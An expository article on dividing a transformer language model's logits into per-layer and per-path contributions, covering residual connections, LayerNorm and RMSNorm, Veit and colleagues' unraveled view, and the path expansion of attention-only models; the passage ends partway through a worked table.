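# Decomposing a transformer's logits into per-layer contributions with the unrolled view of residual networks

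## Residual connections, transformers and logits

A transformer language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The model is a residual network, which means it carries a vector from its first layer to its last, and each layer changes the vector only by adding something to it. The final vector is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers added. The steps from this vector to the logits are almost linear, so one can divide any logit into contributions from each layer.

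Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, divide a transformer's logits into per-layer contributions because doing so takes only one run of the model and some matrix multiplication. Part of this division is algebra that holds on every input, but the rest holds only when a certain quantity is treated as fixed. Claims about what the model would do without a given layer are causal and require an experiment.

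### Residual blocks

In an ordinary deep network each layer's output replaces its input. A residual block keeps the input and adds to it:

$$y = x + f(x)$$

Here $f$ is one or more layers with learned weights, and $f(x)$ must have the same length as $x$. If $f$ outputs zeros, the block passes its input on unchanged.

Residual connections were introduced to train deeper networks. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, trained networks of up to 100 layers by using learned gates to mix each layer's output with its unchanged input. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 34-layer image classifier had a higher training error than an 18-layer one, so they added the input back to the output, without gates. This reversed the order, and the 34-layer network's error on the ImageNet validation images was 25.03%,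 against 27.88% for the 18-layer network.

That first design, the ResNet, applied a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) after each addition, so its final vector was not simply the sum of the blocks' outputs. A few months later, in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) moved the ReLU inside $f$, leaving only addition on the main line. Most transformers have this form. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) remark in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a completely linear main line is very unusual among neural network architectures.

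### One token's way through a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the output. The language models discussed here are decoder-only models, in which a single stack of layers takes in the text so far and predicts the next token. For example, the smallest model in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) is a decoder modeled on Meta's Llama, with 360 million parameters, 24 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and we follow the last token, "in", through the layers.

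**Embedding.** The embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one vector for each vocabulary token, and the model looks up the vector for "in". This vector has 1,024 entries in this model, a number called the width and written $d$. It is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Each token position has its own residual stream. "Attention Is All You Need" also adds a vector encoding the token's position. The Llama-style model instead uses rotary position embeddings, which act inside the attention layers and add nothing to the stream.

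**Attention layer.** Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, 16 in this model. Each head takes the residual stream at every position, in a normalised form $n_j$ described below, and multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score. A softmax (the function that also produces the final probabilities) turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, and a mask gives every later position a weight of zero. The head's output at position $i$ is then

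$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, n_j$$

where $W_V$ is the head's value matrix and $W_O$ its output matrix (their product is the head's OV matrix). A head *attends* to the positions where its weights are large. In the example, a head at "in" might put most of its weight on "Tower" and add information from that position to the stream at "in".

Vaswani and colleagues join the heads' results end to end and multiply the resulting vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up the outputs. The second method takes more computation, but it justifies treating each head as a separate contributor.

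**MLP layer.** The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. In its original form it multiplies the normalised stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to width $d$:

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, n)$$

The entries of $g(W_{\text{in}} n)$ are the layer's neurons. Llama-style models use a gated version, $W_{\text{down}}[\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}} n) \odot W_{\text{up}} n]$, where SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In the gated version, the neurons are the entries of the vector in brackets, and this model has 3,072 in each MLP layer.

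The model adds the attention layer's output to the residual stream, then the MLP layer's output, and does this 24 times with different weights each time. Papers usually count each pair as one layer, so a "24-layer" model has 48 residual blocks, 24 attention and 24 MLP. Its final residual stream is the sum of 49 vectors, the initial embedding and the 48 block outputs. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so its final stream is the sum of 65 vectors, or 1,057 if each head is counted separately.

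Elhage and colleagues say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it takes its input through a linear projection and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output back. Anything that writes to the stream is a *component*: the embedding, an attention layer or one of its heads, an MLP layer or one of its neurons.

**Final normalisation, unembedding, softmax.** After the last layer the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the *unembedding* matrix $W_U$, which has one row $u_t$ for each vocabulary token $t$. The logit of token $t$ is the dot product

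$$z_t = u_t \cdot n$$

where $n$ is now the normalised final stream at the last position. Some models use one set of weights for embedding and unembedding, among them the original transformer and the 360-million-parameter model above. The models in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) have separate ones. The division of logits works in either case. A softmax over the 32,000 logits gives the probabilities, and with luck "Paris" gets a large one.

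### Which steps are linear

A map $f$ is linear when $f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b)$ and $f(ca) = c\,f(a)$ for any number $c$. Applying a linear map to each term of a sum and adding the results therefore gives the same output as applying it to the whole sum. This can fail for a nonlinear map, and there is then no single correct way to divide the output among the terms.

| Step | Linear in its input? |
|---|---|
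| Looking up the embedding | Yes |
| Adding a component's output to the stream | Yes |
| Computing attention weights | No: products of queries and keys, then a softmax |
| A head's output, with its attention weights given | Yes |
| MLP layer | No: the function $g$, or the gate |
| Normalisation: subtracting the mean, multiplying by the gain | Yes |
| Normalisation: dividing by the vector's size | No |
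| Unembedding | Yes |
| Softmax over the logits | No |

Some models also add constant vectors, called biases, at several of these steps. A bias makes a step affine (linear plus a constant) and adds a constant term to the sum.

Most of the nonlinearity is inside the components. This makes it hard to explain why an MLP layer produced a particular output, but the sum still holds because that output is a fixed vector once the model has run. The only nonlinear operation between the final residual stream and the logits is the division in the last normalisation. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the logits as the sum of the head outputs, the MLP layer outputs and the embedding, each multiplied by $W_U$. Their equation omits the last normalisation, which has to be included for a real model.

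### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Transformers use two kinds of normalisation. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to make training faster and more stable. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries it computes the mean and standard deviation of those entries,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}(x_k - \mu)^2},$$

and returns

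$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned vectors that stay the same for every input. The statistics $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are computed from the vector being normalized, so they differ between token positions. Implementations often add a small constant to the divisor, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) mentions, to avoid dividing by zero.

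Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the subtraction of the mean did little for training and removed it:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}$$

Across the tasks tested, the simpler version performed about as well and cut running time by 7% to 64%. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use it, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

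When the entries of $x$ average to zero, the LayerNorm and RMSNorm formulas agree, apart from the bias $\beta$. Centring the weights of the preceding linear layers can sometimes ensure this. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives conditions under which this centring allows RMSNorm to replace LayerNorm without changing the model's predictions. Even when the mean is not zero, subtracting it is a linear step, so it can be applied to each term of a sum separately.

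RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the whole vector, so normalising each component's contribution separately can give the wrong total. For example, let $x = (3, 4)$ be the sum of $(3, 0)$ from one component and $(0, 4)$ from another, with a gain of one. The root mean square of $x$ is about 3.54, so RMSNorm gives $(0.85, 1.13)$. Normalising the two parts separately gives $(1.41, 0)$ and $(0, 1.41)$, which add up to $(1.41, 1.41)$. Dividing both parts by 3.54 instead gives the correct total, which is why practical calculations use a frozen scale.

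Where the normalisation sits also matters. Vaswani and colleagues placed it on the main line, after each addition: $\text{LayerNorm}(x + f(x))$. In that *post-norm* design every later normalisation rescales everything that earlier layers wrote, and the final state is no longer a plain sum of layer outputs. The *pre-norm* design normalises only the copy that the layer reads,

$$x \leftarrow x + f(\text{Norm}(x)),$$

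and leaves the stream itself alone. Ferrando and colleagues say that modern models consistently normalise before each block, which is a little too strong: *LayerRoPE* (2026), a comparison of 16 released models, includes GPT-OSS 20B and Llama-3 8B as pre-norm models but also OLMo 2, which normalises only the output of each block. Pre-norm is the case to have in mind unless the text names another.

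### Why only differences between logits matter

The softmax converts the logits into probabilities by

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

where $s$ runs over the whole vocabulary. Add the same constant $c$ to every logit. The numerator gains a factor $e^c$, every term of the denominator gains the same factor, and the two cancel. The probabilities stay exactly as they were. For two tokens $a$ and $b$ the denominator drops out altogether:

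$$\log \frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b$$

If "Paris" has a logit of 14 and "Rome" a logit of 12, the model gives "Paris" $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the probability of "Rome". Logits of 1,014 and 1,012 would give the same ratio, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. Saying that a model "prefers" one token to another just means that the first token has the higher logit.

A component's share of a single logit can mislead. A layer that adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" seems to make "Paris" more likely, but if it adds 3 to all 32,000 logits, that addition has no effect on the probabilities. The shares can also change when the model's predictions do not. Adding an arbitrary vector $v$ to every row of the unembedding matrix shifts all the logits for a given input by the same amount, $v \cdot n$, where $n$ is the vector the matrix multiplies, so the probabilities stay the same.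 But each component's share of the "Paris" logit may change by an amount that depends on $v$. Its share of the difference between the "Paris" and "Rome" logits does not change, because $v$ cancels when one row is subtracted from the other. Careful researchers therefore report a logit difference, the logit of one token minus that of a chosen alternative, and name the alternative.

A component's share of a logit difference describes a sum that the model has already computed. To find out what a prediction depends on, researchers use *ablation*, which means running the model with a component's output replaced by zeros, by an average, or by its value on another input. Elhage and colleagues, for example, replaced the output of every attention head in a small model with zeros and recorded the resulting loss, which measures how badly a model predicts. The result of an ablation can differ from the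 component's share because later layers receive a changed stream and may write something different. We therefore need to settle both how much of a model's preference for one next token over another each layer wrote and what we can conclude from that number.

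## Two ways to write a residual network as a sum

One line of algebra settles how much each layer wrote. A better-known expansion of the same network has exponentially more terms, and it fails for almost every network in use. People confuse the two because both start from the same equation. Let $y_0$ be the vector that enters the first block and $y_i$ the vector after block $i$:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

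### The layer sum

Write the equation for the last block, $n$. Replace the $y_{n-1}$ that stands on its own with its own equation, and repeat until you reach $y_0$, leaving the inputs of the functions alone:

$$\begin{aligned} y_n &= y_{n-1} + f_n(y_{n-1}) \\ &= y_{n-2} + f_{n-1}(y_{n-2}) + f_n(y_{n-1}) \\ &= \dots = y_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(y_{i-1}) \end{aligned}$$

This is the *layer sum*. It has $n+1$ terms and is exact in any plain residual network, because the derivation doesn't depend on what $f_i$ does. Each $f_i$ could be an attention layer, an MLP layer or a lookup table.

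Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Vision Transformer from the View of Path Ensemble*, derived the same sum for transformers that classify images and tested its terms. They let every layer of a 12-layer model run on its normal input but left some terms out of the final sum. The last layer's term alone gave 78.70% accuracy on ImageNet, the last three terms gave 80.22%, and all 13 terms gave 80.31%. The first nine layers still contributed to the three-term result, because the last three layers had received their output as input.

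The sum also does not predict what an intervention will do. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, points out that if you add a vector $v$ to the stream halfway through the network, the final stream does not simply shift by $v$, because the outputs of the later layers change too. The layer sum still holds for the altered run, but with new terms.

### The path sum

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, substituted everywhere, including inside the functions. For three blocks this gives

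$$\begin{aligned} y_3 = {} & y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) \\ & + f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big) \end{aligned}$$

They called this the *unraveled view* and described the network as a collection of paths from input to output. A path either enters or skips each block, so a binary code can label it. In a three-block network, 101 is the path that enters blocks 1 and 3 and skips block 2. Each block doubles the number of paths, so a network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, which is 8 for three blocks and about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ for the 54-block network in their experiments.

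The equation is correct, but it has four terms and not eight. To give every path a term of its own, you have to split $f_3(a+b+c)$ into $f_3(a) + f_3(b) + f_3(c)$, and do the same for $f_2$. Only then do you get the *path sum*:

$$\begin{aligned} y_3 = {} & y_0 + f_1 y_0 + f_2 y_0 + f_2 f_1 y_0 \\ & + f_3 y_0 + f_3 f_1 y_0 + f_3 f_2 y_0 + f_3 f_2 f_1 y_0 \end{aligned}$$

That step requires linear blocks. A NIPS (now NeurIPS) reviewer of *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) raised this objection and added that with nonlinear blocks only $i+1$ paths exist after $i$ blocks. The layer sum also has $i+1$ terms.

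Two blocks acting on a single number are enough to show the failure. Let $y_0 = 1$, $f_1(y) = 2y$ and $f_2(y) = \max(0, y-2)$. The first block outputs 2, so $y_1 = 3$. The second block receives 3 and outputs 1, so $y_2 = 4$. The layer sum is $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$, as it must be. The separate paths give something else:

| Code | Path | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | $y_0$ | 1 |
| 10 | $f_1(y_0)$ | 2 |
| 01 | $f_2(y_0) = \max(0, -1)$ | 0 |
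| 11 | $f_2(f_1(y_0)) = \max(0, 0)$ | 0 |
| | Total | 3 |

The missing 1 appears because $f_2$ received the sum $1 + 2$. Neither number alone would have exceeded the threshold of $f_2$, and nothing in the network determines which path the 1 belongs to.

You can repair the sum by linearising the block. In the run, $f_2$ was above its threshold, where it equals $y - 2$. If you hold it in that state, the four paths give 1, 2, 1 and 2, a constant term adds $-2$, and the total is 4. Elhage and colleagues similarly obtain an exact path expansion of attention layers by holding the attention patterns fixed.

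### The gradient really is a sum over paths

Although the path sum usually fails for the output, it is exact for the gradient. Let $J_i$ be the Jacobian of $f_i$, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, taken at the input that the block actually received. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial y_0} = (I + J_n)(I + J_{n-1}) \cdots (I + J_1)$$

For two blocks, this multiplies out to $I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1$, with one term for each of the four paths. For $n$ blocks, there are $2^n$ terms. The expansion holds even when the blocks are nonlinear, as long as their derivatives exist, because matrix multiplication distributes over addition.

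In the example above, $J_1 = 2$ and $J_2 = 1$, so the derivative is $(1+1)(1+2) = 6$, and the four paths contribute $1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6$. Raising $y_0$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 4 to 4.6. But $J_2$ equals 1 only because the second block receives an input of 3 in the full network. If it received only the original input of 1, its derivative would be zero. A path in this expansion therefore can't run by itself as a small network.

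Another NIPS reviewer doubted that counting paths adds much, even where the algebra is valid. The product $(1+x_1)(1+x_2)\cdots(1+x_n)$ also expands into $2^n$ terms, but it is hardly exponentially more complex than $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n$.

### Deleting and reordering blocks in image classifiers

Much of the unraveled view's lasting influence comes from its experiments. Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG, a conventional network without residual connections. They did not drop any blocks while training the ResNet, so it was not trained to work with blocks missing.

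They first deleted one block at a time, replacing $y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$ with $y_i = y_{i-1}$. Deleting any layer of the VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a block of the ResNet made no noticeable difference, except that deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution lowered accuracy modestly. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet behaved similarly.

They then deleted several blocks at random. With 10 gone, the error was around 20%, and with 20 gone, performance collapsed. Veit and colleagues describe the loss up to 10 blocks as slight, which is generous given that the intact network's error was 6.10%. Still, 10 deletions leave only $2^{44}$ of $2^{54}$ paths, or about one in a thousand. (They give one in a million, which is an arithmetic slip.)

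Their explanation is that deletion mostly removes long paths. A path survives only if it enters none of the deleted blocks, so with $d$ blocks deleted the surviving fraction of paths of length $x$ is

$$\binom{n-d}{x} \bigg/ \binom{n}{x}$$

For $n = 54$ and $d = 10$, this is 34% of the paths through 5 blocks, 1.5% of those through 17, and 0.04% of those through 27.

In a third experiment, they swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks of the same size. The error rose smoothly as the order moved further from the original. This is surprising if you think of each block as building on the one before it, because the shuffled network applies some late transformations before early ones.

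### Which paths carry the gradient

In a network with 54 blocks, $\binom{54}{k}$ paths go through exactly $k$ blocks. This number is largest at $k = 27$, and over 95% of all paths go through 19 to 35 blocks.

To find out which paths matter in training, Veit and colleagues ran a batch of images forward through the whole trained network. In the backward pass, they picked $k$ blocks at random, sent the gradient through $f_i$ in those blocks and only through the skip connection in the rest, and recorded its size at the input. They did this 1,000 times for each $k$. The gradient's size fell roughly exponentially with $k$. They multiplied it by the number of paths of each length and concluded that almost all the gradient comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

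That percentage is less reliable than it looks. The gradients of different paths are vectors that can partly cancel, so multiplying the number of paths by a typical gradient size gives the most they could contribute together. A NIPS reviewer also noted that gradients can be small because a layer has little left to learn, and these measurements came from a trained network.

The retraining experiment is better evidence. Veit and colleagues trained a new network using only 23 of its 54 blocks, chosen at random, for each batch, so the path lengths centred on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for normal training. The difference was not statistically significant, so the long paths were evidently not needed for training.

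### What "ensemble" means here

An ensemble normally consists of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Veit and colleagues write that residual networks are not strict ensembles. They claim only that error changes smoothly with the number of remaining paths, as it would with the number of models in an ensemble. Their earlier title said that residual networks "are" exponential ensembles, and they credit the reviewers with suggesting the published title.

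The paths share weights and train together, and their separate outputs need not add up to the network's output, as the two-block example shows. *The Information Pathways Hypothesis* (Hussain, Zaki and Subramanian, 2023) uses "self-ensemble" in another sense, for sub-models that differ in which tokens attend to which.

One of the reviewers proposed a simpler explanation for the deletion results, which is that each block's output is small compared with the running total. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (Chang, Meng and colleagues, 2017) measured this in a 110-layer ResNet. The outputs were tiny compared with the inputs, except in the first block of each stage (a run of blocks working at one resolution). Deleting or moving a block with such a small output barely changes what the later blocks receive.

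This explanation seems stronger than counting paths because the size of the outputs can explain why some deletions hurt performance more than others. Counting paths doesn't distinguish between deletions, since deleting any block removes exactly half the paths.

### The rival reading: iterative refinement

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, asked how a layer in one of these supposed subnetworks could work when its input keeps changing. They proposed that the blocks in a stage all estimate the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate and the rest improve it. Deleting a block then gives the next one a slightly worse version of its usual input.

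In their formal version, $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, $A_i$ is the value it is converging to, and the error averages zero over the data:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

They checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet. The mean error was close to zero in the first three stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. The fourth stage fitted less well, and its estimates were too low on average.

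Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, defined refinement by its effect on the loss $\mathcal{L}$. If the block outputs are small, a first-order expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(y_n) \approx \mathcal{L}(y_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(y_{i-1}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_{i-1}}$$

A block therefore reduces the loss when its output points against the gradient. They found that block outputs in trained networks do point this way, most clearly in the later blocks. But in two of the four designs they tested, the first block changed the representation by up to twice its original size, and deleting it severely hurt performance. So the same network can build new features early and refine them later.

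### Do language models behave the same way?

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens (2023)* reports what its authors believed was the first replication of the deletion experiment in transformers. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely worsened the model's predictions.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted whole layers (attention and MLP together) and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. These models are old and small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, but intervening on the first layer was again catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them. Lad and colleagues hypothesize that residual connections let training form ensembles of shallow subnetworks.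 Later layers may also compensate for a deletion, which makes the missing layer look less important than it was.

Whether two layers count as interchangeable also depends on the test and the model. The preprint *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared copying one layer's weights over another's with exchanging the two layers' weights. In Qwen3-8B, the two tests identified different layers as safe to remove, and removing the layers chosen by the exchange test did several times less damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests guided removal about equally well.

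Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, directly tested whether later layers build on earlier ones in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten school-level maths problems. They skipped a layer and measured how much each later layer's output changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later outputs considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little but still affected the current prediction. The second-half layers seem to make separate adjustments to the next-token probabilities, which is about the closest the evidence comes to showing that layers act as an ensemble.

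The separation is not complete, because Csordás and colleagues also found scattered pairs of layers, some far apart, in which one layer depends directly on the other's output. They mention that Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but a larger loss on mathematics.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that the fraction of layers doing more than refinement stayed roughly stable. Models did not use more of their depth when they were trained to write long chains of reasoning or when they worked on competition maths. But where refinement starts depends on how you measure it. In the 64-layer, 32-billion-parameter base model, the layers' outputs began to reinforce the stream around layer 43 on one benchmark,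 while the provisional predictions began to resemble the final ones only around layer 60.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth? (2025)* describes those provisional predictions as "Guess-then-Refine". Early layers favour common tokens, and later layers revise these guesses as information from the context comes in.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tried to distinguish refinement from averaging. If layers refine the answer along a smooth path, successive updates should point in similar directions. If layers make similar estimates with different errors, adding layers should average the errors out. In Pythia models, the middle layers changed the residual stream by small, even amounts, and neighbouring updates were little correlated, which favours averaging. Using about 200 data points from the 2022 Chinchilla models, they also estimated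 that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls as depth to the power $-1.2 \pm 0.3$, roughly in inverse proportion.

The scaling result alone does not distinguish averaging from smooth refinement, which produced the same inverse relation early in training in their small test networks, before the exponent rose to about 3. Their case for averaging therefore also relies on the weakly correlated updates, and it covers only the middle layers, since the first and last behave differently. The averaging they propose is over layers, so it needs only the $n+1$ terms of the layer sum, not the $2^n$ paths.

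## The path expansion in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits"

An attention layer is linear when its attention weights are held fixed, so a transformer built only from attention layers can be written exactly as a sum over paths. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic wrote out this sum for attention-only models with zero, one and two layers and used its terms to explain what the models had learned. Their equations omit biases and normalisation.

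### An attention layer as a sum of heads

An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs because the layer's output matrix $W_O$ splits into blocks of columns, one block for each of the $H$ heads. If $r^h$ is the result vector of head $h$, then

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^H \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^H \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, r^h$$

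This is ordinary block multiplication, so it holds for any weights and any input. The typical model in the article has 12 heads of 64 dimensions and therefore a width of 768, so each block is 768 rows by 64 columns. No head takes the output of another head in the same layer as input, so the model can compute the 12 terms independently.

Each head in turn splits into two parts, its attention weights and its OV matrix $W_{OV}$. If $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

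$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ form the *attention pattern* $A$, a table with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it. The OV matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head writes for a given source. If a head at "in" gives "Tower" a weight of 0.9, it adds $0.9\, W_{OV}\, x_{\text{Tower}}$ to the stream at "in". A weight of 0.45 would halve the length of this vector without changing its direction.

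The attention pattern depends on a different pair of matrices, the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$. Apart from a constant scaling, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ equals $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. A head's four matrices therefore matter only through two products, the QK matrix, which determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix, which determines what it writes. If you double $W_V$ and halve $W_O$, every value vector changes but the head's output stays the same. Elhage and colleagues use the products only for analysis, since running a model this way would be extremely inefficient.

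They write a head as $A \otimes W_{OV}$. The symbol $\otimes$ (a tensor product) means that you multiply the vector at every position by $W_{OV}$ and then mix the positions using the weights in $A$. Two of these operations in a row make another one of the same kind:

$$(A_2 \otimes W_2)(A_1 \otimes W_1) = (A_2 A_1) \otimes (W_2 W_1)$$

### Holding the attention patterns fixed

A model computes its attention patterns from the same stream that the OV matrices act on, so treating the patterns as fixed needs some justification. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model on a text, recording every head's pattern, and then running it on the same text again with the recorded patterns in place of newly computed ones. The logits are the same, and in the second run they are a linear function of the input tokens.

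The frozen model is guaranteed to match the real one only on the text that supplied the attention patterns. If you change "Eiffel" to "Leaning", the real model computes new patterns while the frozen model keeps the old ones, so their logits will generally differ. The path sum is therefore exact for a given text with its patterns held fixed, but it does not predict how the model responds to a different text.

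*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the stream is additive but not linear with respect to anything very useful to researchers. This is a fair objection to Elhage and colleagues' description of the stream as having a "deeply linear structure". Their expansion still works, however, because dividing up logits that the model has already computed requires only additivity and fixed attention patterns.

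### Models with no layers and one layer

A model with no layers embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it:

$$T = W_U W_E$$

The product $W_U W_E$ is a table with one logit for every pair of current token and next token. The model has no information about earlier tokens, so it can do no better than match *bigram statistics*, which record how often each token follows another. Training should push $W_U W_E$ towards the logarithms of those frequencies. The match can only be approximate, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens the table has 2.5 billion entries, while two matrices of width 768 have only about 77 million weights.

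The same term appears in the expansion of every deeper model, where it is called the *direct path* because it runs straight from the embedding to the unembedding along the residual stream. It can still affect only bigram predictions. Other terms cover some of these, and Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path often helps with cases that general grammatical rules miss, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

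Adding one attention layer puts a factor in the middle, and multiplying it out gives one term for the direct path and one for each head:

$$\begin{aligned} T &= W_U \Big( I + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h \Big) W_E \\ &= W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big( W_U W_{OV}^h W_E \big) \end{aligned}$$

Here $I$ leaves the stream unchanged, and $W_U$ and $W_E$ act on each position separately. With 12 heads, the expansion has 13 terms. Each head's matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ is another table of 2.5 billion entries that lists how much attending to a given source token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. Each head also has a table, $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$, that lists how strongly each current token attends to each source token.

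Together the two tables describe *skip-trigrams*, patterns of three tokens such as "keep … in mind", in which the source token can be far back in the text. The tables also explain a kind of error that Elhage and colleagues frequently found in the weights. If one head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because the current token, "in" or "at", affects only how strongly the head attends to "keep". When the head attends to "keep", its OV matrix raises both "mind" and "bay".

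Most heads in the paper's one-layer models mainly copied, which means that attending to a token raised that token's own logit. The paper tests for copying with the eigenvalues of $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that a group of tokens raise one another's logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. The measure isn't conclusive, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

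Elhage and colleagues call the one-layer model an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models. "Ensemble" fits this model better than it fits Veit and colleagues' image classifiers, because here the members' logits add up to the logits of the whole. A single member is still hard to interpret, since a head may have a zero entry for a useful skip-trigram only because another head already provides it. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the model this way to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but there are far too many numbers to keep in mind.

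### Two layers and virtual heads

With two attention layers there are two factors to multiply out:

$$\begin{aligned} T = {} & W_U \Big( I + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2} \Big) \Big( I + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1} \Big) W_E \\ = {} & W_U W_E + \sum_{h} A^h \otimes \big( W_U W_{OV}^h W_E \big) \\ & + \sum_{h_1, h_2} \big( A^{h_2} A^{h_1} \big) \otimes \big( W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E \big) \end{aligned}$$

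In the last two lines, $h$ runs over the heads of both layers, $h_1$ over the first layer and $h_2$ over the second.

| Kind of path | Terms with 12 heads per layer |
|---|---|
| Direct path | 1 |
| Through one head | 24 |
| Through a first-layer head, then a second-layer head | 144 |
| Total | 169 |

The total is $13^2$ because at each layer a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip the layer. For the same model, the layer sum has 25 terms when every head is counted separately. The path sum divides each second-layer head's term into 13 parts, one for what the head moved from the original embeddings and 12 for what it moved from the outputs of the first-layer heads.

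A small example shows that the parts add up. It has two token positions, two layers with one head each, and a residual stream with a single entry, which starts at 2 in the first position and 4 in the second. The first position can attend only to itself. At the second position, each head splits its attention equally between the two positions. The first head's OV matrix multiplies by 1 and the second head's by 2.

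The first head adds 2 at the first position, making 4, and adds $(2+4)/2 = 3$ at the second, making 7. The second head then adds $2 \times (4+7)/2 = 11$ at the second position, for a final value of 18. The paths give the same total:

| Path | Value at the second position |
|---|---|
| Direct | 4 |
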